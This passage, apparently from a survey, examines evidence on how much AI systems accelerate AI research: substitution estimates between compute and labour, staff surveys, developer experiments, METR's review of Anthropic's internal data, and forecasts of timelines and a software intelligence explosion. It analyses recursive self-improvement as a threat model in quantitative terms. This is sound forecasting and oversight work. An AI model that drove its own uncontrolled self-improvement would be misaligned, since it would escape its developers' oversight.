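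The one-third ratio comes from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs used 10 percent. The sources may define training differently, but the gap is large. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

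The sample also has only 27 yearly observations, and the date ranges listed for the four companies add up to only 25. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts mix researchers with sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu consider the data for their first method better. But they note that adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the answer if that method is correct, and it changed the answer completely. A forecaster should consider both possibilities instead of averaging them into a σ of about 1.2.

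### Replies to the compute argument

Epoch AI has used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that limited compute would quickly end a software-only explosion. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that manufacturing is a good guide.

The manufacturing studies cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of AI labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show more substitution, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around the more abundant input. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

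The studies also account for extra workers but not for smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was 6×, which is the ceiling for unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4 and equal shares, so either the guess or the formula is wrong. The survey is small, but it is at least about AI research.

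Davidson also argues that researchers with a fixed supply of chips can still run more experiments, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. An opponent can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers, much as he did to Josephson, that the number of such experiments worldwide has fallen over ten years and progress hasn't slowed.

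The comments weaken that answer. In them, Davidson guesses that the number of such experiments at a single company has fallen only a bit, and allows that it may not have fallen at all in recent years. One commenter notes that a company could keep spending half of its compute on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of its main run. If each company has kept up its supply of these experiments, steady progress is no evidence that they are unnecessary.

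Another commenter makes a better argument against the simple CES formula. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and human labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips. Davidson finds this convincing for raw compute but less so for near-frontier experiments, because their supply has changed much less.

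The same commenter imagines a company with OpenAI's chips whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best employee is no better than OpenAI's median. That company would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefit of better staff to run out at exactly the level of today's researchers. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from better AI researchers, though it doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

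Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests that it matters sooner. With 1,000 times as much labour and equal shares, progress is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as effective compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

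### Giving research teams different budgets

Ho and Whitfill think that statistics on existing data have little more to offer and that researchers should run experiments. Their most direct proposal is to assign compute budgets to researchers at random and compare how much progress they make. They don't specify a design, but one might look like this:

| Part | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Sample | 28 teams of two experienced researchers |
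| Treatment | 8 H100 chips for half the teams and 80 for the others |
| Task | Three months improving the same open training recipe |
| Outcome | Compute-equivalent gain, which a separate group measures at a larger training size |
| Cost | About $9.5 million |

The cost assumes $300,000 a year for each researcher and $2 an hour for each chip. If the log gains of the teams with 80 chips are on average 2.5 times as large as those of the teams with 8, the exponent on compute is log₁₀ 2.5, or 0.4. With 28 teams, the standard error would be about 0.1 if results within each group typically vary by a factor of 1.8. With a fourfold difference in compute instead of a tenfold one, the same precision would require about 75 teams.

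Repeating the experiment with different team sizes would give the exponent on labour. Compute's share, ε, is the compute exponent divided by the sum of the compute and labour exponents. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, an ε of 0.67 gives a frozen-compute return of 0.5, and progress fizzles out, while an ε of 0.3 gives a return of about 1.3, and progress accelerates. Measuring ε this way would therefore change a take-off forecast more than another study of past growth rates would.

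Measuring ρ is harder because it takes experiments that change both inputs. With equal shares and a ρ of −0.4, doubling either labour or compute alone multiplies output by 1.38, and doubling both multiplies it by 2. Under Cobb–Douglas, doubling one input would multiply output by 1.41, and no affordable experiment could distinguish that from 1.38. A tenfold increase in one input multiplies output by 2.4 instead of 3.2, a difference that is much easier to detect. But teams of 20 are expensive, and they may work differently from teams of two.

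In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed experiments that randomly assign labour and compute budgets among the data they wanted from AI companies, and noted that such experiments are expensive. They suggest replacing the human staff with AI agents, which would make it cheap to vary labour by a factor of ten or a hundred and to repeat every run. This would also test AI labour, the kind that matters in an intelligence explosion, though only on tasks that agents can already do.

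Their cheapest suggestion is a survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the answers were 1.2×, 1.4× and 1.7×, the exponents on labour and compute would be 0.26 and 0.49, which makes ε about 0.65. Such answers would be almost no help in estimating ρ, for the same reason as before, so it would be better to ask about tenfold changes too. Managers also have little experience of doubling one input alone, and those who want more chips may exaggerate how much the chips would help.

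METR found that each further 1 percent improvement in the nanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. If efficiency is proportional to total past effort raised to the power r, a 1 percent improvement takes 1 percent of total past effort divided by r. The $2,500 figure then implies that r equals the total value of past labour divided by $250,000, so r would be 2 if that labour were worth $500,000. The labour total leaves out compute and the years of published research that entrants relied on, so r would describe the contest and not AI research as a whole.

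### Testing small experiments against large ones

Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling experiments to find out whether researchers can use small runs to discover what works in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues published a similar experiment a few months later, but they tested innovations that had already succeeded. To learn how strongly compute limits discovery, an experimenter should instead take perhaps 50 untested ideas, measure each at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and check how well the rankings hold at 10²¹ FLOP.

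A run of 10²¹ FLOP takes about 700 hours on one H100 at 40 percent of its maximum speed, or $1,400 at $2 an hour. Testing 50 ideas with three random seeds each would cost about $200,000 at this size and $2 million at 10²² FLOP. If the small runs picked out most of the best ideas, near-frontier experiments would matter less, and a forecaster could give more weight to the σ of 2.58. If the ranking of ideas changed completely with scale, the estimate close to zero would be more plausible. Today's largest training runs use tens of thousands of times more than 10²² FLOP, and only the leading companies can test whether the pattern holds at that scale.

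The experimenter could also ask human researchers and AI systems to predict the large-run results from the small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the ability to extrapolate from smaller experiments has the same effect as more compute. If this ability stays constant, it doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. But if better AI systems can learn more from each small run, the effective number of experiments will rise even when the supply of chips doesn't.

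## Measuring how much AI systems speed up AI research

The formulas in the previous section treat AI assistance as extra research labour. A forecaster who wants to use them therefore needs to know how much uplift AI provides now. No company can observe this directly, since it has no second copy of itself working without AI. Researchers rely on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
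|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | Whether they are right |
| Controlled tasks | How well AI does, or helps with, a chosen task | Work that nobody can set or grade as a task |
| Output counts | How much code or other work staff produce | How much the extra output is worth |
| Break in the capability trend | Whether a company's models are improving faster | Why they are improving faster |

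People often quote a number from one row as if it belonged to another. For example, a researcher could do some tasks ten times as fast as before and get twice as much work done overall, while their company's models improve 1.5 times as fast as before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines what it would mean for AI to make a company's staff 4× as productive. The company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Mythos is a line of large models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached the 4× level.

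### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a perfect measure of uplift wouldn't give the speed of progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is the Cobb–Douglas formula again, with a little more weight on labour than on compute. Doubling the pace with compute unchanged requires labour to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, also guesses that overall progress would double at an uplift of around 3.5×, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

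How much labour it takes to double the pace of research depends on labour's weight, which is about a third based on Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. At that weight, doubling the pace takes about 8× the labour.

| Uplift | Pace, labour weight 0.55 | Pace, labour weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 3.5× | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| 8× | 3.1× | 2.0× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 2.3× |

In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right and everyone at the company had the same gain, progress would be two to four times as fast (last row).

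### What staff report

Anthropic's staff have reported bigger gains with each generation of models. LessWrong user wunan quotes a thread about an earlier survey in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2× and a mean above 3×. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the average at about 12× by October 2026, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the questions and the people answering them changed.

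The 12× figure comes from informal staff polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for one person isn't the same as a speed-up for the whole company.

The answers could be too high for several reasons. One is that people may think of the tasks where AI helps most. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at work that used to fill 40 percent of the week, the same week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/12, or 63 percent, as long, an uplift of only 1.6×. Even if that work had filled 80 percent of the week, the uplift would be under 4×.

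People may also confuse speed with value. Suppose a researcher used to make one chart for each experiment and now asks Claude for ten. Making ten by hand would have taken ten times as long, but the researcher wouldn't have done it, because the first chart was the most useful. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in its own survey of AI users, asking one question about the increase in speed and three about the increase in the value of what they produced. METR still calls surveys flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately, but thinks they are cheap enough to be worth running alongside other evidence.

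METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a staff survey, concluding that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the report's other evidence was not public either, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

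The same criticisms apply when a survey suggests that AI helps a lot, so a forecaster shouldn't dismiss the February survey and then use the October polls. The polls are still some evidence that AI is helping more than before, since it would be odd for staff to double their estimates within months if nothing had improved. But they provide very little evidence about the size of the gain.

### Counting code

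Anthropic also reports, in *When AI builds itself*, that its engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality.

Kwa used economic models to work out what the 8× might imply. He assumed that each line is as useful as a line from before 2025, and no wordier. All the models he tried then gave an uplift of more than 2× from coding agents alone. The calculation below is a simplified version with made-up shares. If research output is proportional to code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is the share of coding in a researcher's job, then 8 times as much code multiplies output by 8^s:

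| Coding's share of the job | 8× as much useful code | 4× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.0× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| One half | 2.8× | 2.0× | 1.4× |

The columns on the right show the result if half or three quarters of the extra code is padding. AI systems tend to write longer code than people do, and code is now so easy to produce that staff may build tools they would once have gone without. So the result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, which Kwa states but doesn't test. He thinks companies should collect better data on code output than line counts.

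The 8× figure is also consistent with Anthropic's statement at the launch of Mythos Preview that its overall research speed-up was well short of 2×. With a labour weight of 0.55, an uplift of 2× to 2.8× would raise the pace of progress by 1.5× to 1.8×.

Another common number is the share of work that AI does, which is different from a speed-up. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. If that 26 percent needed no human time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work, and by the formula above progress would be 1.2 times as fast. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the saving is smaller. On the other hand, Claude may be doing projects that nobody would have had time for.

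### Experiments with developers

A randomised experiment can test whether people are right about their own speed. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on software projects they had known for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, and for each one the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

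According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. They believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

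The study that found a 19 percent slowdown is the best evidence that people misjudge their own uplift, but it tested old tools. It would be a mistake to use its result as an estimate for 2026, or to assume that people still overestimate their uplift by exactly 1.5×. If they did, a reported speedup of 12× would mean an actual speedup of 8×.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers did not want to work without AI and refused to take part. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so those who remain would show a smaller speed-up than the typical developer. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure how long some developers spent on each task.

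This problem will get worse as AI improves, because developers will give up more by working without it. Researchers could instead give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. A developer who would refuse to work without AI, however much they were paid, might accept last year's model on some tasks. The experiment would measure the gain from one generation to the next, and researchers could multiply several such gains together to estimate the total speedup. As with ablations, the product would be wrong if the gains overlap.

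### Testing agents on research tasks

A company can also give an AI system a research task and see how well it does alone, instead of timing people with and without AI. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run faster. Early models sped it up about 3×, and a more recent one about 52×.

This is a big improvement in skill, but Anthropic's own training runs are unlikely to become 52 times as fast. The task starts with code that nobody has optimised, whereas Anthropic's engineers have been working on the real code for years. Progress in the nanoGPT speedrun also slowed considerably once the easy improvements were gone. A computer can also score the task within minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that work.

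*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two questions from machine-learning papers that the original researchers had not yet published, so the answers could not have been in the training data. In this kind of test, called a "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the same question as a human team, and the team then judges the result. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one of the two tests with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome.

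Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, and the authors may have judged a rival version of their own work more harshly than an ordinary reviewer would. But the result fits the other evidence fairly well. If agents are good at engineering but poor at deciding what is worth doing or when a result is convincing, researchers who supply that judgement will get large gains, while agents working alone will produce little of value.

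Companies are also running out of hard tasks with automatic scores. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its task evaluations were saturating, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). When every new model scores near the maximum, the tests can't show whether models are still improving.

### Fitting a break in the trend

A change in the pace of progress should eventually show up in the models themselves. The usual method is to fit a line with one bend to the scores of a company's best models:

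score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date and τ is the date of the break. The score rises by b a year before τ and by b + c a year afterwards, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. If a score rose 15 points a year before the break and 30 afterwards, the rate of progress would have doubled.

To find τ, the researcher tries every plausible date, fits the other three numbers each time, and keeps the date that gives the smallest errors. But a line with a bend chosen this way always fits at least as well as a straight line, even if the trend hasn't changed. This is why Ho and colleagues' test often found an acceleration in simulations that had none. The researcher should therefore run such simulations before concluding that the trend changed, or choose the date in advance for a reason unrelated to the scores.

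The date of the break has a large effect on the size of the acceleration. Anthropic uses AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, to follow its models. In the model card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company fitted a line to eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. If the break came T years before Mythos Preview, and the new line runs straight from the break to that model, the acceleration is 1 + 5.8/(13.6 × T):

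| Time from the break to Mythos Preview | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6× |
| 6 months | 1.9× |
| 12 months | 1.4× |
| 24 months | 1.2× |

The extra 5.8 points are the same in every row, but a later break spreads them over a shorter period. The same model can therefore support a claim of 3.6× or 1.2×, depending on when the break is placed.

The measured acceleration also depends on when the baseline starts. In Ho and colleagues' benchmark study, growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. A baseline with equal time before and after that date would average 0.52, so steady progress at 0.69 would look like a 1.3-fold acceleration.

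A third difficulty is telling a faster trend from a single jump. Mythos Preview might have been unusually good because it was unusually big. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists a large one-off rise in training compute among the possible explanations. If that were the whole explanation, later models would stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line, whereas if the slope had doubled, the gap would grow by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old line, but it is weaker than Mythos Preview and so isn't part of Anthropic's frontier. Researchers needed to see later frontier models to decide between the two explanations, and some of those were not public.

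### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got to see them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, and on 5 November they published their conclusions. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

METR asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. The company gave METR:

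- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys, code counts and documents on research that AI did on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free access to models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

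The central finding is that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's staff put the acceleration at about 2× in their own overall judgement, but wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3× or 3×.

The judgement is less certain than the statistical interval suggests, because the interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, points out that the estimate varies even more with the choice of method. It ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× across the choices METR examined, and was 1.4× with models from all developers instead of Anthropic's alone.

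The 1.4× figure for the whole industry's frontier deserves more attention than it has received, because it is a better starting point than Anthropic's higher figure for forecasting AI in general. Part of Anthropic's acceleration could come from a slow start, and METR itself lists reasons to think that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. Progress at the industry's frontier wouldn't have that problem. But a true acceleration at one company would also look smaller when averaged with others, so the lower figure doesn't show that the higher one is wrong.

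METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7× in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models. These include three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, and that the internal models rule this out, or at least, on a weaker reading, make it much less likely.

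METR lists several reasons why it might be wrong. AECI consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Chan and Huamani report the same caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This bias is serious because AI help is probably most useful for improving skills that have a clear score. In the other direction, METR notes that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that AECI had sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

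METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or compute would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might limit progress. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

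Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the deletions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but thinks publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. His argument is reasonable if the causes are new methods that rivals could copy. It is less convincing for figures such as the growth of research compute, which rivals couldn't copy and which would help outsiders judge how much of the acceleration came from AI.

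### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2. METR stresses that the 80 percent figure is very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

The guess is based partly on ruling out the most obvious rival explanation, since METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It is also based on interviews and surveys in which staff described large gains from AI, which METR considers consistent with a doubling of the pace. The interviewees said the help came mainly from AI assisting people, though there were signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more.

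Better methods, data and organisation could all have arrived at the same time as better AI tools. Tadepalli objects in particular that Anthropic's research compute also grew, and thinks AI therefore accounts for less than half of the speed-up. Companies use research compute to test ideas, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection.

The formula from earlier shows how much research compute would have to grow. If the pace doubled, then

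labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 = 2

and AI's share, on a logarithmic scale, falls below half once compute contributes more than √2. That happens when research compute is more than 2.2 times what the old pace would have required. A smaller rise is enough if Anthropic also hired faster. With 1.8 times the compute and 1.3 times the human staff, these two inputs would speed up progress 1.5-fold, which leaves AI with 41 percent of the doubling and an uplift of about 1.7×.

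Neither figure is implausible for a company whose revenue grew as fast as Anthropic's did. But the compute Anthropic uses to run AI agents should count towards AI's contribution, because it provides the extra labour. Only the compute used for experiments supports the objection. METR had figures for spending on agents and compute in many areas and still arrived at 80 percent, so its staff presumably considered this. However, they may have divided the compute differently, and the public version doesn't include the numbers needed to settle this.

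A further calculation raises the estimated uplift instead. Capability grows partly because training runs get bigger, and METR thinks this part didn't accelerate. If bigger runs had supplied half of the old pace, then for the total to rise from 1 to 1.9, the other half, from better algorithms and data, must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, a 2.8-fold increase. Labour would have had to rise 6.5-fold to cause that increase alone. With METR's 80 percent, AI would have doubled the pace of progress in algorithms and data, which implies an uplift of about 3.7×.

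METR's staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely for much the same reason, since it would require a remarkable increase in inputs other than training compute. Their finding is more credible because they weren't looking for it. An error in the 1.9× would also matter a lot, because at 1.4× the same calculation gives an increase of 1.8× in algorithms and data, and labour alone would have to rise only 2.9-fold.

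### Anthropic's public estimates

In November, METR published a second report, which reviewed the risk report Anthropic had released on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the risk report covered the period to 15 July and disclosed that Model 2 existed. In it, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

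METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's estimates have since gone up. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5× or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7×.

Part of the disagreement could come from timing and definitions. Anthropic was describing July, while METR was describing October, after two more models had finished training. But METR had the private version and was assessing the period the report covered, so timing alone is unlikely to explain its criticism. Anthropic was also comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI help, while AECI measures it against Anthropic's past pace. The two comparisons can differ in either direction. For example, if AI sped up research by 1.2× in 2025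 and by 1.8× a year later, progress would have accelerated only 1.5-fold between the two dates.

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and built the bioanchors model, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. On 5 November he wrote that the company planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

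## Turning the measurements into timeline and take-off forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, arrives in 2027. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote it, later put his median date for an AI that could take over AI research at around 2030. According to Zvi, Lifland moved that date to 2027 after METR published its report on Anthropic.

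Forecasts like Lifland's combine a timeline calculation with a take-off calculation. Working through simplified versions of both by hand shows which inputs most affect the results.

### From an efficiency rate to a date

The timeline calculation converts growth in effective compute into points on a capability scale, then counts the years until the score reaches the level that a milestone seems to need. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If efficiency is worth as much as compute, then

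ECI points per year = 6.5 × (ln G + ln F)

where G is the yearly growth factor of training compute and F is the yearly gain in efficiency.

As a milestone, take an 80 percent time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used the rule that five ECI points double the horizon and got about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A month is nearly four doublings more, or about 20 points. With training compute growing 4.5× a year from September 2026, the dates are:

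| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | ECI points per year | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.8× | 12 | April 2028 |
| 3× | 13.5× | 17 | November 2027 |
| 10× | 45× | 25 | July 2027 |

The slow and fast dates are only nine months apart, even though the efficiency rates differ greatly. This is because compute growth supplies much of the progress in every row and the milestone is fairly close. For a milestone 60 points away, the gap would be over two years.

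The bottom row has a problem, because ECI has not been rising by 25 points a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, puts the current pace at 15. The 6.5 comes from comparing models of different ages, so it probably credits compute with some of the effect of better methods. A forecaster who believes in a 10× efficiency rate should therefore use a smaller number than 6.5. The table below chooses the number in each row so that the total comes to 15 points a year:

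| Yearly gain in efficiency | Points per factor of e | Date if compute keeps growing 4.5× | Date if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7.9 | January 2028 | December 2032 |
| 3× | 5.8 | January 2028 | November 2029 |
| 10× | 3.9 | January 2028 | November 2028 |

The efficiency rate now makes no difference while compute keeps growing, because every row has to reproduce the same past trend, but it matters a great deal if compute stops growing. The dates in the last column are probably too early, because some past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs.

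The choice of milestone matters too. Raising the milestone from a month-long task to a year-long one adds 18 points, or 14 months at the current pace, which is more than the whole spread in the first table.

### Replacing the time horizon with uplift

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's forecasters used to estimate the effective compute needed for this milestone from METR's time horizons. But they didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether time horizons will start to grow faster than exponentially, which can change the forecast date by years.

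They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20× for the automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

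| Change to the inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4× | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04× | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs 32× | September 2028 |

The target is the least troublesome of the three inputs and improves on the time horizon. Today's uplift is the most troublesome. The 1.04× figure is Kokotajlo's lower bound, from METR's second experiment with developers, and the 4× figure is the average in an Anthropic staff survey.

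The doubling time depends on those surveys too. Staff reported 1.25× and then 4× seven months later, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The *Update* argues that staff exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time unless it had been getting worse. That is true if staff overstate the gain above 1 by a constant factor. But if they overstate their whole speed by about 1.5×, as the developers in METR's first experiment did, then the reported 1.25× was actually a slowdown and the doubling time can't be calculated.

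A third method uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters guess how much a company will be earning when it first has an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

### From a benchmark score to real work

All these methods assume that benchmark scores or surveys are informative about real research. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* tested this assumption for time horizons, using data that OpenAI and Google had published on their staff's use of AI. He found that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons calculated from ECI were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long. His 16-minute figure for OpenAI is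 higher than the company's own because he allowed for impossible requests and faulty tools.

METR had expected some of this gap. It defines task length as the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33× to 3.3×, less than two doublings of the horizon. If ECI rises 15 points a year, a constant 3.3× gap would delay a forecast by about seven months, and a constant 33× gap by about 20 months.

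A growing gap delays the milestone much more. Going from a 16-minute horizon in October 2026 to a one-month horizon takes 9.3 doublings. The milestone arrives in late 2029 if each doubling takes five ECI points, or at the end of 2032 if real work is harder to improve at and each takes ten. In September, Naam reported that OpenAI's figure was about 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, with little sign of growth by July. He also found slower growth than the forecasts from June to October.

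But staff probably give harder tasks to better models, so a flat success rate could hide real improvement. Companies could check this by giving old and new models the same random sample of past requests. OpenAI's first data set also counts whether a model finished without human help, but a researcher who steps in after ten minutes may still have saved a day. This is why METR could find a large speed-up at Anthropic while Anthropic's own chart, as Naam notes, shows no research task that Claude completed autonomously. The company data are therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of when AI will work alone for a month, but they are weaker evidence about uplift, which doesn't require AI to work alone.

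### The take-off recursion

Take-off calculations start when AI can do the research, and they use the same formula as the estimates of research returns. With compute fixed, each doubling of efficiency changes the time needed for the next one by a factor of

2^(β(1−r)), where r = λ(1−ε)/β

Here r already includes the penalty for fixed compute. With β = 1, an r of 1.3 makes each doubling 19 percent shorter than the last, and an r of 0.3 makes it about 60 percent longer. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about ten months with r = 1.3 and just over four years with r = 0.3.

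With r above 1, the formula reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) avoids this by assuming a limit to how good software can get, and lowering r after each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. It begins with AI that replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. The main inputs, each with a wide range, are:

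- **The initial speed-up of software progress**: 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×.
- **The starting value of r**: 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limit**: a further gain in efficiency of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

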